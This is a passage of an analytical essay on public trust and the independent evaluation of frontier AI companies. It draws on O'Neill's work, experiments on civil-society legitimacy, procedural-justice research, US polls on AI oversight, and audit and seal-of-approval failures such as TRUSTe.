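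In a simple model, a general rise in trust helps people only if enough companies deserve it. Suppose a share *t* of companies deserve trust. People rely on a deserving company with probability *a* and gain *B*, and rely on an undeserving one with probability *b* and lose *L*. Their average gain is *taB* − (1 − *t*)*bL*. If good publicity raises *a* and *b* by the same amount Δ, the average gain changes by Δ[*tB* − (1 − *t*)*L*], which is positive only when *t* is greater than *L*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the benefit, more than 90% of companies must deserve trust for the rise to help.

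Suppose 80% of companies deserve trust, and people gain 1 from trusting a company that deserves it and lose 9 from trusting one that doesn't. Making people ten percentage points more likely to trust either kind of company leaves them worse off by 0.1 on average. A monitor that exposes bad companies, and so makes people ten points less likely to trust those companies alone, leaves them better off by 0.18. Almost any rise in trust helps with vaccines, where the benefit is large and the risk small. Frontier AI is closer to the example with the large loss if its possible losses include a catastrophe.

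O'Neill thought that systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give the public evidence it can use. Some systems do neither. Medical consent forms, for example, are often so complex that patients sign without understanding them, which protects the doctor from liability but does little for trust. She told auditors that polls generally showed trust falling over the decades in which accountability had become stricter, and asked whether stricter accountability was the wrong remedy. In a later talk, however, she found little evidence in the polls that trust had fallen. Her case against excessive accountability therefore depends more on examples like consent forms than on any trend.

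Onora O'Neill's example of good evidence that someone is trustworthy was a shop that takes back socks and asks no questions. She trusts the shop because it has made itself vulnerable to her. An AI company does something similar when it gives up its veto over an evaluator's report, and it would make itself more vulnerable by also giving up the power to end the evaluator's access.

### Climate negotiators and the people who rate them

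The best-known experiments on civil society and perceived legitimacy concern climate policy. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer of ETH Zurich published three in 2013, using international participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Gampfer summarised the results in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* (2013).

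In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants that climate negotiations should be transparent and representative, told others that negotiations should produce an effective result, and told the rest nothing. Participants then chose five people to represent their country at the next UN climate conference. Most picked a roughly even mix of officials and civil society representatives, and what they had been told made no difference to their choices. People apparently liked including civil society, but not necessarily for the reasons that political scientists give.

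In the second, one group saw a delegation of only officials, and the other saw one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Participants rated how transparent and representative the negotiations would be, and whether the delegation had the skills to reach an effective agreement that was good for their country. The two groups' ratings barely differed. Participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives and rated environmental groups, scientists and officials about the same.

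In the third, participants rated one of these delegations and then learned that its membership would change the following year. Ratings of its transparency, representation and effectiveness fell sharply when the change removed civil society and rose substantially when it added civil society.

Gampfer concluded that governments could increase support for climate policy by involving civil society more. The third experiment supports this better than the second, in which the mere presence of civil society had almost no effect. People may find it hard to rate a delegation without another to compare it with. Participants who answer the same questions twice, with one change in between, may also guess that the researchers expect the change to matter.

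If people respond mainly to changes, an AI company will gain the most trust when it announces that evaluators are coming in, whatever they later find. The gain may fade once people are used to it. The company would then lose more trust by expelling the evaluators than it would have by never inviting them, which gives evaluators a little bargaining power.

Bernauer, Gampfer and colleagues later tested whether the results held outside democracies, in an experiment with 932 people in China (*Could More Civil Society Involvement Increase Public Support for Climate Policy-Making?*, 2017). Participants welcomed civil society organisations other than business ones, though most did not prefer them to government agencies. Including such organisations improved ratings of transparency by 14% and of representation by 24%. Bernauer and colleagues suggested that this could increase support for climate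 policy, but people may find a process open and still object to the cost of the policy.

They also pointed out that few civil society organisations in China are independent of the government. Ratings of transparency and representation rose there even though most of these organisations could offer little independent scrutiny.

### Procedure, results and unwelcome decisions

The climate experiments varied who took part and left the results of the negotiations open. In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg compared procedure and results directly. In late 2016 they surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, divided into seven groups. People in six of the groups each read a short description of one quality of an international organisation, such as how democratic its procedures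 were or how fair its results were, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. They repeated this for the UN Security Council, the UN climate convention and the International Monetary Fund.

Democratic, technocratic and fair qualities of both procedure and results affected confidence. The most qualities mattered for the Monetary Fund, fewer for the Security Council and the fewest for the climate convention, so evidence from one policy field may be a poor guide to another, including AI. A detected effect can also be small. With about 820 people in each group and an assumed standard deviation of 2.5 points, such an experiment would usually detect a shift of about a third of a point on the 11-point scale.

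The psychologist Tom Tyler made the most influential case that fair procedures make authorities more legitimate. For his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone and about half of them again a year later. People who thought the police and courts treated them fairly were more likely to see them as legitimate, and those who saw them as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. The risk of punishment mattered less. In later work, he and others stressed that people want a chance to speak, neutral decision-makers, respectful treatment and signs that the authority means well.

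Tyler relied on people's reports of their own conduct, and field trials have had mixed results. At half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations, police in Queensland, Australia, used a polite script that explained their reasons, and drivers who heard it thought better of the police. A Scottish trial modelled on this one did not improve trust, and drivers who met the retrained officers were less satisfied.

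People can also accept a procedure because they were heard, even if they had no influence on the decision. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley reported an experiment in which students worked towards a target set by the experimenter. Some could give their opinion before the decision, some only after it was final, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke afterwards, and so had no power in Arnstein's terms, thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

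Fair procedure matters less to people who care a lot about the outcome. In 2000, American federal agents seized Elián González, a six-year-old Cuban boy, from relatives in Miami so that he could return to his father. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen surveyed Americans before and after the raid. Those with strong moral convictions about where the boy belonged judged the raid mainly by whether it produced the result they wanted, and their earlier view of how fairly the authorities were acting had little effect on their judgment. In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and colleagues also found, in a large set of experiments on political decisions, that procedure had some effect but whether people liked the decision mattered far more.

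Chile showed the same limit on a national scale. *Fair Process Matters* observes that nearly all successful efforts to renew a constitution in recent decades involved wide public participation, but unsuccessful efforts may have involved it too. In 2020, 78% of Chilean voters chose to replace their constitution. An elected convention with equal numbers of men and women and reserved seats for indigenous peoples wrote the draft, and the public could propose articles by collecting enough signatures. In 2022, 62% of voters rejected the draft.

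People who want a moratorium on frontier AI resemble Skitka and Mullen's respondents with strong convictions. A well-run consultation is unlikely to satisfy them if it ends with the company releasing its model. It is more likely to satisfy the many people who have no settled view.

### Whom Americans want to oversee AI

Polls on AI have found wide support for independent oversight. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% of American adults wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. Respondents could choose more than one answer. The first two figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% must have chosen both independent experts and the government. Some people evidently want outside experts to work alongside the state rather than replace it.

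Fathom (2025), which campaigns for independent verification of AI, surveyed 2,036 Americans a few months later and got the same top answer, but the rest were in a different order. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety.

| Survey | Question | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
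|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Who should test AI before release? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom, 2025 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | 56% | 35% (federal) | 50% |
| Verasight, 2026 | Who should have the final say? | Not an option | 49% | 16% |

Independent experts ranked first whenever they were an option, while the order of the government and the companies depended on the question's wording. The questions differ, though, and someone can think that companies understand AI best and still not want them to assess their own work. The polls' sponsors also have their own views. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a slower and more cautious approach to AI, found that Americans most wanted international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations to decide on the development of advanced AI, with technology companies fourth.

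More recent polls had similar results. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reported another survey in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025. Respondents most trusted independent experts outside both government and the industry to do the regulating.

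These answers show support for expertise more clearly than for civil society. "Independent experts" could mean METR, a university laboratory or a firm of consultants, but probably few people take it to mean a trade union or a digital rights group. Verhaegen, Ecker-Ehrhardt and Quack argue in *The role of nonstate actors for the legitimacy of global governance institutions* that whether people want to include such organisations depends on what they expect them to contribute, such as expertise, representation or transparency, and on how technical the subject is. If so, advocacy groups might get more support in a poll about who should decide which risks are acceptable than in one about who should test a model.

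In spring 2025 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, surveyed 2,000 American adults. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reported that 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% rated it 10. The question mentioned a nonprofit as one possible overseer. RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, but did not list nonprofits as an option. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Partnerships between governments, or between government and business, were the most popular of the other options.

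Sargent and colleagues read this as support for shared oversight. It may be, but managing an AI system is a different job from checking it. Someone could want a public-private partnership to run AI and an outsider to inspect the partnership. The study also found that people who rated monitoring as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing it over "none of the above" by about 23%.

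When Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough about the situation to have an opinion. About two thirds of the rest chose the government. By O'Neill's standards, admitting ignorance is better than guessing confidently. In the same survey, 89% wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before release, so people want someone qualified to check these systems even when they don't know who that would be.

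Trust in government also changes for reasons unrelated to how well officials oversee AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the government could regulate AI effectively. The most likely reason is that a Republican was president. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that, across more than 30 countries, people in Southeast Asia were the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans were more sceptical, although the EU has the most demanding AI law.

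Polls like these measure what people want in general, not whether a particular arrangement, such as METR's at Anthropic, makes anyone trust a company more. An experiment could describe the same model to several randomly assigned groups and change only who had tested it: the company alone, a regulator, or a nonprofit with or without the right to publish. It should also vary how much access the nonprofit had. If people trusted a nonprofit that saw almost nothing as much as one that saw everything, companies would gain as much trust from weak oversight as from strong oversight.

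### Labels that hide weak checks

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, worried about this in *The Audit Society* (1997), which describes how auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. Auditors could rarely inspect the work itself in any depth, so they inspected the organisation's systems for controlling it. A hospital could pass by having a well-documented procedure for handling complaints, whether or not its patients were well cared for.

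Power called audits "rituals of verification". They reassure people, but outsiders can hardly tell how much checking was done. The public tends to think a clean audit means nothing is wrong, while auditors promise something much narrower. When a scandal exposes this gap, people usually demand more audits. Power also saw that audits can make organisations worse, as staff spend their time producing whatever the auditors can check.

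He was less convincing on what should replace audits, since somebody who cannot inspect a hospital has to rely on someone who can. Checking a company's own controls, as Transluce's pilot at OpenAI does by examining the quality of the company's tests, can also be useful as long as readers don't take it for a judgement that the models are safe.

A seal of approval can mislead people when the checks behind it are inadequate. TRUSTe, an American company, sold a seal to websites that met its privacy standards. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the checks did not keep them out. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it claimed to carry out, and the company settled for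 $200,000.

Suppose again that 80% of companies are sound. A careful check passes 95% of sound companies and 10% of unsound ones, so about 97% of the companies with its label are sound. A lax check passes 95% of sound companies and 80% of unsound ones, so about 83% of the companies with its label are sound, barely more than the 80% without any check. If unsound companies are also more likely to apply, so that only 60% of applicants are sound, the lax check's figure drops to 64%. A person who relies on the label is then less likely to end up with a sound company than one who picks at random, yet the label could look the same in all three cases.

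O'Neill argued in *Trust and Transparency* that openness destroys secrecy but may not limit deception. A company could publish a long evaluation report that omits the important test. A label is less likely to mislead if its awarder must also publish how many applicants failed. If none ever has, the applicants may all have been good companies, but readers would know to ask whether they were.

### When honesty costs trust

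The public may trust monitors too little when they admit what they could not check. METR told its readers that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and some of them probably trusted the assessment less as a result. An evaluator that had not mentioned the redactions might have looked more authoritative.

Some of that loss of trust is justified, because a conclusion that nobody can check deserves less confidence. The harm comes when people trust a candid monitor less than a silent one that saw no more than it did. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, a Dutch scholar of public administration, tested something close to this in 2010 with the minutes of a local council. People who read a restricted version thought the council less honest than people who saw no minutes did. People who saw fuller information thought it less competent, perhaps because real decision-making is messier than most people imagine.

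Admitting uncertainty about a number seems to lower trust only slightly. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in all. Some participants read a plain figure, and others read the same figure with a statement of how uncertain it was. The small drop in trust in the numbers and their source came mostly when the statement was in words, such as that the true figure could be higher or lower, rather than a numerical range.

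That evidence suggests that giving a numerical range for Anthropic's speedup should have lost METR little trust. A notice that unnamed evidence is missing is more like the vague verbal statement, since readers cannot tell how much the evidence would matter. METR helped by saying which conclusions depended on redacted material. If the company allowed it, METR could also give its estimate with and without that material.

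The experiments covered topics such as unemployment and global warming, where the uncertainty came from the limits of the data. Readers may react more strongly when a company with a stake in the result has removed the evidence. They may also blame the company that chose to redact more than the evaluator, as Grimmelikhuijsen's readers blamed the council.

An evaluator that competes for funding or access still has an incentive to hide its limits if its rivals hide theirs. The AEF-1 checklist reduces that incentive, but only if journalists, regulators and donors treat a missing checklist as a worse sign than one that lists several restrictions.
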